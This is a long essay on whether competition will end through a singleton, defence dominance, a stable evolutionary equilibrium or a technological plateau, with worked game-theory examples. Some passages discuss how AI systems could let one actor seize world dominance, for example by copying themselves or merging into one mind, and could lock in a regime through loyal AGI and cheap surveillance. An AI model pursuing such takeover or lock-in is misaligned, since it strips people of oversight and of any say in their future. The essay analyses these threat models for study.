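- A superintelligent machine would qualify if nobody could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might enforce a few background rules so unobtrusively that people hardly noticed it.
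- If all advanced cultures came to hold essentially the same values, then those cultures and their shared values would together form a singleton.
- A moral code could have the same effect if it told its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed it, and could tell who didn't, the rest would gain by joining.

A singleton can contain many people and groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. Competition may therefore continue inside it, but the singleton decides what wins. Bostrom describes this as reshaping the fitness function, the rule that determines how well each kind of agent reproduces.

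Suppose that the tireless digital workers in Bostrom's "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario multiply by 5% a year, while others that keep some time for play multiply by 3%. If they start in equal numbers, the first kind makes up 87% of the population after a century and nearly all of it after five centuries. A levy on copying that slowed the first kind to 3% would keep their shares constant. Such a levy would be dangerous for a single country because its neighbours' workforces would outgrow its own, but a singleton would not face this danger because it has no neighbours.

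The lack of neighbours is also a danger. When an ordinary state stagnates, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, or it may copy what works elsewhere. Bostrom points out that none of these would correct a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. A singleton might therefore choose to explore, but it would have no rivals pushing it to do so.

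### How one actor could come to dominate

Conquest is the most obvious route to dominance, and uneven economic growth could make it possible. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration might take a country from 15%, roughly the current share of China or the United States, to 95%. Its economy would have to grow about 108-fold relative to the rest of the world's, compared with about 17-fold for Britain. This would take about 20 years if the country grew 30% a year and the rest of the world grew 3%. It would take about 160 years if the country grew at an ordinary 3% and the rest of the world stagnated.

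Several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, in which case none would pull far ahead. Wealth also may not be enough for one country to dominate. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. A coalition with 95% of world output might be unable to conquer the countries that produce the other 5%. But a country might not need a large economic lead if it alone learned to block nuclear missiles.

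Countries could instead unite by choice, perhaps by giving international bodies the power to enforce their decisions. These bodies now rely mostly on incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build weapons. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow if people saw it as the only way to stop arms races and similar problems. Countries created both the League of Nations and the United Nations in response to world wars.

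Bostrom also sees a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to city-states, nation states and international organisations, and thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. Assadi acknowledges the trend but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Neither fact is much evidence about the future, since a world government has been technically feasible for only a short time. It may also be hard to foresee where a union would come from. In the year 600, someone asking who might unite the Middle East and North Africa would have compared Persia with Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam.

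AI could also let one actor become dominant by removing a limit on the size of empires. Conquered land supplies the resources to conquer more, but the first successful empire did not take over the world, partly because rulers had to rely on people who could betray them. A pharaoh who sends an army abroad needs a general, who may decide to become pharaoh himself, and tax collectors, who may keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it. Separate AI systems might also read one another's internal states, or merge into a single mind. As that mind grew, staying outside it might become less attractive. It would probably need goals that all its members could accept, so it might care about a wider range of things than a conqueror would.

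Assadi doubts that AI systems would necessarily trust one another so easily. If they resemble scaled-up versions of current machine learning systems, they may understand their own code hardly better than we understand our brains. Even ordinary code can be written to deceive careful readers. A 2015 programming contest asked for software that would appear to verify nuclear disarmament honestly while secretly cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

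### Why a small yearly chance adds up

A singleton could be likely in the long run even if all of these routes are unlikely in any given year. The argument has four steps:

1. In every year without a singleton, there is some chance that one forms.
2. That chance does not dwindle towards zero.
3. A singleton, once formed, never ends.
4. The probability that one exists therefore keeps rising towards certainty.

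Finnveden and colleagues make the same argument about stable states of society in general. If a singleton has a 0.1% chance of forming each year, the probability that one has formed after n years is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is about 63% after 1,000 years, 95% after 3,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

These figures change a lot if singletons can end. Let a be the yearly chance of entry and b the yearly chance of exit. If p is the long-run probability that a singleton exists, entries and exits must balance, so (1 − p) × a = p × b. This gives

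p = a / (a + b).

With a at 0.1%, the results are:

| Yearly chance of exit | Average life of a singleton | Chance that one exists after 1,000 years | Long-run share of time with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | endless | 63% | 100% |
| 0.001% | 100,000 years | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 61% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 43% | 50% |
| 1% | 100 years | 9% | 9% |

When exit is as likely as entry, the world keeps switching between having a singleton and not having one, and spends half its time in each state. A singleton is the normal state only if exit is much rarer than entry. The first two rows are almost identical after 1,000 years, so even long observation might not show whether a singleton was permanent.

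Permanence is a very demanding standard. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a singleton needs a yearly chance of ending below about 1 in 1.4 million. Assadi notes that even a world government that lasted a million years would rule for only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can still support life.

The second step can fail too. If the chance of entry starts at 0.1% a year but halves every century, the chance that a singleton ever forms is only about 13%. The chance could fall like this if people scatter through space. Finnveden and colleagues mention the possibility that many independent groups will set off in different directions, after which global coordination could become permanently impossible. If permanent dispersal and a permanent singleton were equally likely each year, each would be the final outcome half the time. The accumulation argument therefore supports ending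 up in some permanent state, but not necessarily a singleton.

### Why exit might be rare

Past regimes were likely to lose power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A world government would face no foreign states, and new technologies would stop appearing once there were none left to discover.

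The rest of their case relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. A regime could use loyal AGI systems to run its army, police and power stations, so it would not need the cooperation of people who might turn against it. The systems also would not age, though this may matter less than it seems. According to one analysis that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer without ageing. Succession may have had a larger effect on ideology in the Soviet Union and China.

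Computers could preserve a regime's goals very accurately. If each stored copy of a file has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check, a majority vote among three copies has about a 0.03% chance of losing the correct version. With five copies the chance is about 0.001%, and it keeps falling exponentially as more are added. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the regime would keep them far apart.

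Accurate storage does not stop a mind from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest keeping an untouched original and restarting it whenever a difficult case comes up. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the Constitution means. The original would need to learn something about the new situation, which might change its views too. To reduce this risk, the regime could give several copies the facts in different orders and compare their answers. It could also reset its working systems often and have copies less exposed to new ideas approve those systems' plans.

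Rebels would still have to evade surveillance. By one estimate, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching everyone would have cost several times the output of the world economy, but the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. MacAskill suggests that a later regime might not need to watch anyone, because it could design its citizens to support it.

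A regime would not need all of this technology from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses them to become secure for another 20, and uses those to become secure for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of failure falls quickly enough. If the risk stays at 5% per stage, the regime has about a 25% chance of surviving the 27 stages it takes to reach a billion years. If the risk starts at 5% but halves at each stage, the regime has about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

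Finnveden and colleagues claim that such stability is feasible, but mostly don't address how likely it is. They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could avoid drift by giving up growth and new ideas. They are less sure that AGI systems would reliably keep their goals. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. This strong claim depends on technology nobody has built, but a singleton that lasted for a small fraction of that time would still suppress competition for longer than humans have existed.

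### Drift, distance and defectors

The economist Robin Hanson rejected much of this reasoning in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review on the blog Overcoming Bias of an earlier book by MacAskill. Hanson argued that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change. He said that software is immortal too, but needs constant changes and decays anyway. He also argued that immortality doesn't bring dominance, since it is easy to imagine many immortals competing. He was sceptical that one AI would improve itself quickly enough to take over the world.

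No firm or nation has been able to restart its founders and ask them to inspect their successors. This difference only partly answers Hanson's point about drift. Comparing many copies removes random errors, but an argument that persuades every copy would change them all. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments, or even halt technological progress. That would be safe only while nobody outside its control was making progress, so this remedy for drift depends on the institution already being dominant.

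Hanson also worried about attempts to prevent a takeover, because a central power strong enough to regulate competition between nations might become the singleton people feared. In the table's terms, such attempts could raise the chance of entry.

Distance makes drift harder to control. A mind spread around a star would take minutes to send a message from one side to the other, and a question sent to the nearest other star would not be answered for more than eight years. A singleton that settled other stars would have to rely on local minds that shared its goals. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if each expedition has stable goals, all of them will keep the singleton's original goals, and they can agree in advance on how to settle differences.

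But a larger singleton has more places where something can go wrong. If each of a million star systems has a one-in-a-billion chance of defecting each year, there is about a 0.1% chance each year that at least one defects. The singleton would recover if the loyal systems could easily retake the one that defected, but otherwise it would break up one system at a time.

A defector could also arise inside the singleton, as a cancer starts when a cell in the body begins reproducing for itself. Finnveden and colleagues expect loyal systems to outnumber disloyal ones so heavily that any plot needing many steps would be caught. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage where power is centralised. A singleton run by copies of one mind would have the same weaknesses everywhere, like a common strain exposed to parasites. Using several different kinds of mind would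 reduce this danger but make disagreement more likely.

Natural disasters are a smaller problem. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, civilisation would last about a million years on average. AGI systems would probably last longer, because they would not need crops and could run on nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

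Hanson's last objection is that even a singleton on Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the main exception to their argument, and expect a first meeting to be billions of years away. They add that in about 150 billion years the expansion of the universe will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. A singleton that controlled its own group of galaxies by then would never meet another outsider. Given Hanson's objection, a singleton can't be called permanent before then, but whether it lacks rivals for a billion years or forever would make little practical difference to anyone deciding how much to explore today.

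### Many survivors, none able to displace another

Struggles for territory could also end without a single winner under defence dominance, where holding territory or resources is much easier than seizing them. Many actors would survive, and the borders between them would stop moving. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers learned to overcome them. MacAskill argues that the advantage might become permanent if defenders still had it once there were no more weapons to invent.

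Star systems are his main example. If nobody can capture a settled system, whoever gets there first can keep it for as long as they like. They might trade it or give it away, but the first allocation would still largely determine the later ones.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent what he calls an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. They are a world government, strong coordination among many actors, and defence dominance. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that people do not want. In an example of coordination from the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and then moved along by one spot each day. They enforced the system without an outside authority.

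The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers from most good land, but for a long time the sea stopped them from reaching some remote islands, such as the Andamans in the Indian Ocean. The islanders therefore kept their way of life.

Assadi assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if none of these conditions holds. That gives a lower bound on its probability:

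P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

For example, if these probabilities are 60%, 70% and 50%, the bound is 21%. Assadi uses the bound to show how confident someone has to be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't argue for any particular numbers. With three equal probabilities, the bound falls below 1% only if one is at least 78% sure of each condition, given that the earlier ones had failed. The estimate also assumes that humanity avoids extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI, so the unconditional figure is the estimate multiplied by the chance of avoiding both.

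The bound does not measure the chance that competition continues for ever, because even an unchosen future could stop changing. Assadi mentions that competition might produce a stable equilibrium. Strong enough coordination would count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, so the first two conditions overlap. Defence dominance is different because it leaves the rivals in place. They could no longer conquer one another, but they could still compete for customers, copy inventions and win over one another's citizens. The payoffs of those activities could keep changing even if borders stayed fixed.

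### Whether space favours defenders

In a 2025 talk on whether good values can survive competition, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith worried most about agents that value power and growth for their own sake. Most rivals have a reason to negotiate because they would rather avoid a wasteful arms race, but an agent that likes building weapons does not. If defence were easier than attack, the damage would be limited, because others could hold their territory without matching that agent's spending. Carlsmith was surprised at how confidently people told him that space favours defenders.

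One commenter on the published talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80%. Resources in space are far apart, so the first to arrive can prepare defences, while an attacker uses far more resources to get there. But the most efficient large structures might move too slowly to dodge an attack. An attacker might also be able to set off a physical chain reaction that destroys everything in its path. Such an attack would gain no territory, so easy defence against theft would not prevent it.

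The AI researcher Beren Millidge made a more detailed case for defenders in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, while warning readers that he is not a physicist. In an account of the essay for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin describes a war between two civilisations that each control a whole galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, and the attacker has three main weapons:

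- **Lasers** arrive without warning. If the attacker could combine the power of its whole galaxy, it could deliver enough energy to break up the Earth in about a thousandth of a second. But it would be aiming with information 2.5 million years old, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit a star or planet, but not a habitat that kept changing course at random.
- **Projectiles** near the speed of light can correct their aim on the way. At 90% of light speed, though, a defender who saw the launch would have roughly a quarter of a million years to prepare. A small sideways push from a laser would make the projectile miss, and would use far less energy than launching it did.
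- **Invasion ships** have to slow down when they arrive. As a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, they have to carry fuel for braking, and the attacker must spend energy accelerating that fuel as well. Their exhaust would also reveal their position for thousands of years.

An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine objections to Millidge's essay. The largest concerns an error of ten orders of magnitude in calculating how light beams spread. By the standard formula, focusing visible light on an Earth-sized target at the distance involved would take a mirror roughly a million kilometres wide, which is most of the width of the Sun. The review accepts that the essay's main conclusion may still hold. If lasers are harder to focus than Millidge assumed, the attacker's only weapon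 that gives no warning is weaker, which helps the defender.

The case for defence applies to a civilisation that has already spread across a galaxy and prepared for war. A civilisation on one planet is much more vulnerable, because everyone can predict where the planet will be. An earlier post on Millidge's website, *Some Thoughts On Space War And Space Strategy* (2017), calls planets a "deathtrap" and argues that a spacefaring group could easily redirect a large asteroid at one. *Colder Wars* argues that the threat of retaliation, which helped prevent nuclear war on Earth, would not work in space, and that pre-emptive strikes would be almost certain.

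These claims can all be true if the advantage shifts from attackers to defenders as a civilisation spreads out. Conquest would then be easiest, and a singleton most likely to form by force, while everyone still lived on a few planets. If none had formed by the time independent groups controlled many star systems, it might be too late for any of them to conquer the rest. This early period could be short. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to every other galaxy within reach.

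## The view that competition settles into a stable equilibrium

Rivals with fixed borders could still compete for customers and ideas. Even without a ruler or strong defences, that competition might stop changing anything if everyone came to use a strategy that no newcomer could improve on. John Maynard Smith and George Price made this idea precise in 1973, while trying to explain why animals so often settle disputes with threats instead of fighting to the death.

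### What makes a strategy stable

A strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative from a given set can invade. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2018) sets out the definition in *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*. Write u(S, T) for the average payoff to a player using S against a player using T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these holds:

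- S does better against S than T does, so u(S, S) > u(T, S).
- S and T do equally well against S, but S does better against T than T does against itself, so u(S, T) > u(T, T).

Results against S matter most because the newcomers using T are rare and nearly every opponent uses S. If newcomers make up 1% of the population, meetings with S are 99 times as common as meetings with T. Results against T decide the outcome only when S and T do equally well against S.

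The standard example is a contest between two animals over a prize worth 2 units, in which an injured animal loses 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove threatens but retreats if the other animal attacks. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time, so they average 1. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1.

| Payoff to | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
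|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A population of doves is not stable, because a hawk among them earns 2 while the doves earn 1. A population of hawks is not stable either, because a dove among them earns 0 while the hawks lose 1. If a share p of opponents are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. They earn the same amount, 1/2, when p is 1/2.

Suppose everyone fights half the time, and a newcomer fights with some other probability q. Fighting and retreating both earn 1/2 against the established animals, so the newcomer also earns 1/2 against them, whatever its q. Which strategy does better therefore depends on meetings with newcomers. An established animal earns 3/2 − 2q against a newcomer, while newcomers earn 1 − 2q² against each other. The difference is 2(q − 1/2)², which is positive for every q except 1/2, so fighting half the time is an ESS. If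 10% of the population are newcomers that always fight, they earn 0.35 each and the others earn 0.40. Newcomers that fight more make fights more common, which makes fighting less rewarding.

Exploration stops being useful at this equilibrium because an animal that tries a different mix gains nothing, and loses a little if others try it too. An animal still can't predict whether its next opponent will fight, but this is random variation around a fixed average, so studying it doesn't help. Payoffs no longer change, so the total change V from the bandit problem stops growing.

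The animals would earn 1 each if they were all doves, but injuries halve that at the equilibrium. The equilibrium also depends on outside conditions. If an injury reduced an animal's payoff by 8 instead of 4, the stable share of fighting would fall to a quarter.

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) has to withstand only rare newcomers, and a large group of them may still overturn it. Suppose two traders who both use an old technical standard each earn 1 from an exchange, two who both use a new standard each earn 3, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The first trader to switch earns almost nothing, so the old standard is stable. But once more than a quarter of traders have switched, those using the new standard earn more than those using the old one. Traders therefore gain from trying the new standard only if enough of them switch together.

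### Convergence without a ruler

Robin Hanson has applied similar reasoning to values. In an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book, he complained that MacAskill had mixed up two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over and forbid change, or decentralised competition in a stable universe could gradually make the fittest values the most common. Hanson expected decentralised convergence to be slow, guessing that values would converge much faster if central organisations regulated the competition.

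The spread of farming is an example of competition reaching a stable equilibrium. Farmland feeds more people than the same area of hunting ground, so farming societies grew larger and won most conflicts over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers. Assadi suggests that competition among modern institutions hasn't settled in this way because technology keeps changing which of them are useful, so they don't have thousands of years to prove themselves. Assadi cites the old complaint that generals always fight the last war, which assumes that the next war will be different.

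A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether technology keeps changing. Suppose countries with a certain institution start with 1% of the world economy and grow 1% a year faster than the others. They would need about 920 years to reach 99%. If a new technology cancelled the advantage after 50 years, their share would have risen to only 1.6%. If technology stopped changing, even an advantage of 0.1% a year would take them from 1% to 99% in about 9,200 years.

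Assadi adds that a plateau might also make selection harsher. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then push people back towards subsistence. Today, many practices that look like competitive handicaps survive. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Hanson similarly writes on Overcoming Bias that rich people can live long and happy lives while acting on badly mistaken beliefs, because their wealth protects them from the consequences.

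The calculation leaves out imitation. A government can copy a rival's tax system in a few years, without first being outgrown by that rival. This could make convergence much faster, but only if governments copy what works. Assadi describes much of today's imitation as blind. If that is right, imitation may spread handicaps as easily as advantages.

Hanson's earlier Overcoming Bias post, *This is the Dream Time*, predicts that our distant descendants will spread out across space and redesign themselves into a huge variety of creatures. That is compatible with convergence, since an equilibrium can contain many types, as in the hawk-dove game. Hanson later warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Such a cycle is harder to reconcile with convergence.

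### Some contests have no stable strategy

Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no stable equilibrium for competition to settle into. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Anyone who favours one move loses on average to the move that beats it, so the only candidate is to play each move a third of the time. This mix averages 0 against every strategy, including a newcomer who always plays rock, and rock also earns 0 against rock. The mix therefore fails the tie-break, which requires the established strategy to do strictly better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Rock players can become more common by chance, and selection does not push them back to their old share. As they spread, paper becomes more profitable, then scissors, then rock again.

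A small change to the payoffs can determine whether the equal mix is stable. If both players lose 0.1 in each draw, the mix is stable, because newcomers who all play rock keep drawing with one another. If both players gain 0.1 instead, there is again no ESS, and the swings grow larger. Whether a contest like this settles can therefore depend on differences too small to measure between rival firms or forms of government.

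Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported this pattern in side-blotched lizards in California in *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game and the Evolution of Alternative Male Strategies* (1996). Orange-throated males are aggressive and hold large territories containing several females. They do well against blue-throated males, which hold smaller territories and guard their mates closely. Yellow-throated males look like females and slip into the orange males' territories to mate, but they have much less success with the mates of blue males. Over about six years, each colour became common in turn, and no new strategies appeared.

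These examples may be unusual. Melissourgos and Spirakis (2017) note in *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* that large games almost certainly have an ESS if their payoffs are random and independent. Part of the reason is that each of n strategies has a 1 in n chance of being the best reply to itself, which would make it stable. For large n, the chance that at least one strategy is stable in this way is about 63%, and mixed strategies account for the rest. This is the best general argument that an equilibrium will exist, but real payoffs are seldom independent. A male lizard's large territory helps him against one type of rival and makes him vulnerable to another, and connections like this produce cycles.

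Contests between two populations can also either settle or keep changing. Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair (2024), in *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics*, modelled two sexually reproducing species in a contest where one's gain is always the other's loss. If there is an equilibrium in which each species consists of a single genotype and either species would do strictly worse by changing, populations that start close enough to it converge on it. If there is no equilibrium with a single genotype in each species, genetic variety keeps returning for ever.

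But it can almost vanish in between. In their example, each species has three effective types, and both species repeatedly become almost uniform at the same time. Each time, one of them is badly suited to its opponent, and its rare types slowly increase until it escapes this disadvantage. Someone who watched only during a quiet period would think the contest was over, and in a finite population it might be, if the rare types died out by chance.

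### Harmless newcomers can open the way for others

Even an equilibrium that no single newcomer can invade may be displaced by two newcomers in succession. García and van Veelen (2018) explain how in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the paper's simulations, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. After every round there is a 75% chance of another, so a game lasts four rounds on average.

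Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The table gives the average total payoff per game.

| Payoff to | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Always-cooperate | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 7 | 16 | 4 |

A defector can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat, because it earns 7 while the others earn 12. An unconditional cooperator earns the same as everyone else, because its strategy differs from tit-for-tat only in how it responds to defection, and nobody is defecting. Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than 56% of the population, a defector earns more than 12 on average and can spread. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion.

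A population of defectors is also unstable. A player who defects first and then copies the opponent behaves just like the rest, so it can spread by chance too. If such players exceed about 26% of the population, a player who cooperates for two rounds and then copies the opponent has an advantage, because they respond to it by cooperating. The population can then move back to cooperation.

When the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma can be left in this way. García and van Veelen point out that this holds however sophisticated the strategies are. Some situations never arise while everyone follows the established strategy, so a newcomer who would behave differently only in those situations does as well as everyone else. Similarly, a country that lets its defences decay looks no worse off than its neighbours until an aggressor appears.

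To test the theory, they simulated populations in which a strategy could be a decision rule of any length, and mutations could add, remove or change its parts. In populations of more than 500, indirect invasions accounted for over 80% of the moves away from an equilibrium, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. The larger populations spent almost all their time at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain by changing strategy alone, yet they kept moving between cooperation and defection. The fact that competitors are at an equilibrium is therefore weak evidence that they will stay there.

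Random drift takes longer in a larger population, so it might be extremely slow among billions of people. But people may deliberately drop a response they don't use, to save money. If being ready to retaliate costs anything, unconditional cooperators do slightly better than tit-for-tat players as long as nobody defects, so selection spreads them faster than drift alone would.

García and van Veelen conclude that how agents explore matters more than how clever their strategies are. An earlier paper, *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2012), supports this. Most models assume that a mutation can turn any strategy into any other with equal probability, although in nature some strategies are many steps away from those already in use. When García and Traulsen tried other reasonable assumptions, they found less cooperation. So the equilibria that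 a population visits depend partly on which new strategies happen to arise.

### Getting there may take too long

Competitors might never reach an equilibrium, even if one exists and is safe from invasion. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), Artem Kaznatcheev studied a simpler case with no rivals. A population climbs a fixed landscape by changing one trait at a time, keeping only improvements, until it reaches a local peak, where no single change helps. Kaznatcheev showed that on some landscapes, and from some starting points, the number of steps in every uphill path grows exponentially with the number of traits, even if the contribution of each trait depends on only two others. Biologists had usually assumed that a population would reach a local peak fairly quickly.

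A construction by the mathematicians Victor Klee and George Minty shows how a climb can become so long. With one trait, the climb takes one step. Suppose a second trait, once changed, reverses which setting of the first is better. A population that changes the second trait only after finishing the original climb must then retrace that climb. Each trait added in this way doubles the length of the climb and adds one step, so a climb with n traits takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps. With 60 traits, it takes about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ steps. At one improvement per second, that would take more than twice the present age of the universe.

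Klee and Minty's landscape also has short paths to the top, which many search methods find easily. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) instead built landscapes on which every uphill path from a certain starting point is exponentially long. These landscapes have a simple structure, a chain of eight-trait groups in which each group affects only its neighbours.

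On other landscapes, a population can reach the peak in few steps. If every trait has a best setting that doesn't depend on the others, 60 traits need at most 60 steps. If traits interact in pairs, and the links between them form a tree with no loops, the limit is 1,830. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) describes a broader class of landscapes where a population that makes helpful changes at random reaches the peak quickly. On some of these, a population that always makes the single most helpful change takes exponentially many steps to get there.

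The exponential results concern the worst case, and nobody knows how often real competitors face anything like it. Kaznatcheev notes that biologists had fully mapped only tiny landscapes, mostly involving four or five mutations. He also discusses a case where adaptation does seem to finish: when the immune system refines antibodies during an infection, the process usually stops within days, after six to eight changes. Kaznatcheev considers this a poor guide to evolution in general, because natural selection has shaped the immune system to search quickly, and antibody genes mutate about a million times faster than normal. The experimenters also hadn't checked every possible single change to confirm that the antibodies were at a peak.

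Designers may also avoid a long climb. Kaznatcheev and Volgering note that for landscapes with a simple chain structure, efficient methods can work out the highest peak from the structure as a whole. An engineer who understood how the parts of a machine affect one another could do something similar. But no efficient method of any kind can find even a local peak on every landscape of the sort Kaznatcheev studied in 2013, provided that a conjecture most computer scientists believe is true.

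Exploration can become less valuable even if a population never reaches the peak. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* summarises a 2019 paper by Kaznatcheev in the journal *Genetics*. According to the summary, a population on a hard landscape can keep improving without any practical limit while the strength of selection slowly declines, which is consistent with long-running evolution experiments. The rewards for further change therefore shrink without ever reaching zero.

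An equilibrium among rivals is also hard to identify. Deciding whether a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) requires searching for a candidate strategy and then, for each candidate, searching for another strategy that could invade it. Conitzer proved that this problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. He notes the irony that the ESS was supposed to describe where simple evolutionary processes end up. Melissourgos and Spirakis found that the problem remains hard for a wide range of games even when the payoffs vary within certain limits, so the difficulty does not come from a few finely tuned examples.

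Even checking whether a strategy already in use is stable can be hard. Avramopoulos (2015) proved this in *On the computational complexity of evolution*, even for coordination games, where both players always receive the same payoff. For games with more than two players, Blanc and Hansen (2022) placed the checking problem in a class at least as hard, in *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*. Conitzer cautions that the games people actually meet may have a structure that makes them easier. If they don't, competitors could be at a stable equilibrium without being able to confirm it, and would have a reason to keep exploring, like the bandit player who doesn't know that the payoffs have stopped changing.

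### An invention can undo the equilibrium

An ESS is always defined relative to a fixed list of strategies, so showing that a strategy is an ESS doesn't show whether a strategy outside the list could invade it. *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, for example, starts from a set X available to every individual and examines whether any member of X can invade.

In the hawk-dove game, a small change can upset the equilibrium. Suppose one animal in each contest reaches the prize first, and each animal is first half the time. Add a strategy that fights when it arrives first and retreats when it doesn't, which Maynard Smith called "bourgeois". Against the established half-hawks, a bourgeois animal earns 1/2, like everyone else. But two bourgeois animals never fight each other, so each earns 1 on average, while a half-hawk earns only 1/2 against a bourgeois animal. The new strategy therefore spreads.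 Once it is common, any animal that goes back to playing hawk, dove or a mixture of the two earns half as much as the rest.

The half-hawk strategy was stable against every mixture of fighting and retreating, but animals that could tell who arrived first displaced it. Other inventions change the payoffs. If armour reduced the payoff lost to an injury from 4 to 1, fighting every time would be best, and half-hawks would disappear.

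Some claims of stability explicitly depend on limiting which strategies can compete. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* examines a game in which players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. It reports two equilibria that remain stable when mutations keep introducing other strategies, but attributes this partly to the restricted set of strategies.

A longer list of traits can also prolong the search for an equilibrium. *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents* (2026) shows that one extra trait, linked in pairs to existing ones, can produce exponentially long climbs. A single invention could therefore knock a population off its peak and also turn a short climb to the next peak into one that no population would finish.

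Competition can settle permanently only if new inventions stop entering it. This could happen because no useful inventions are left to make. Assadi's long-run argument relies on this, since he expects selection to finish only after technology stagnates. It could also happen because a ruler keeps inventions out, as Japan's government did with guns. The ruler, more than competition, would then be maintaining the equilibrium, which would last only as long as the ruler did.

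Closing the list of strategies would still not produce a stable equilibrium in every contest. The theory behind García and van Veelen's simulations covers every deterministic strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, including those no computer could carry out, so nothing is left to invent within that game. It still has no ESS. A technological plateau could therefore leave competitors cycling among familiar strategies. A ruler could prevent some of these cycles by testing responses that would otherwise go unused, as armies do with drills, and by punishing anyone who had let them lapse. Cooperators who had given up retaliating would then earn less than tit-for-tat players and could no longer spread unnoticed.

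## The view that useful technology runs out

Whether technology will ever reach a plateau depends on how many useful inventions are possible, and on whether anyone keeps looking for them.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He defines technology as all the useful information people can pass on to one another, including language, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings. The conjecture therefore covers new ways of organising a firm or an army as well as new machines.

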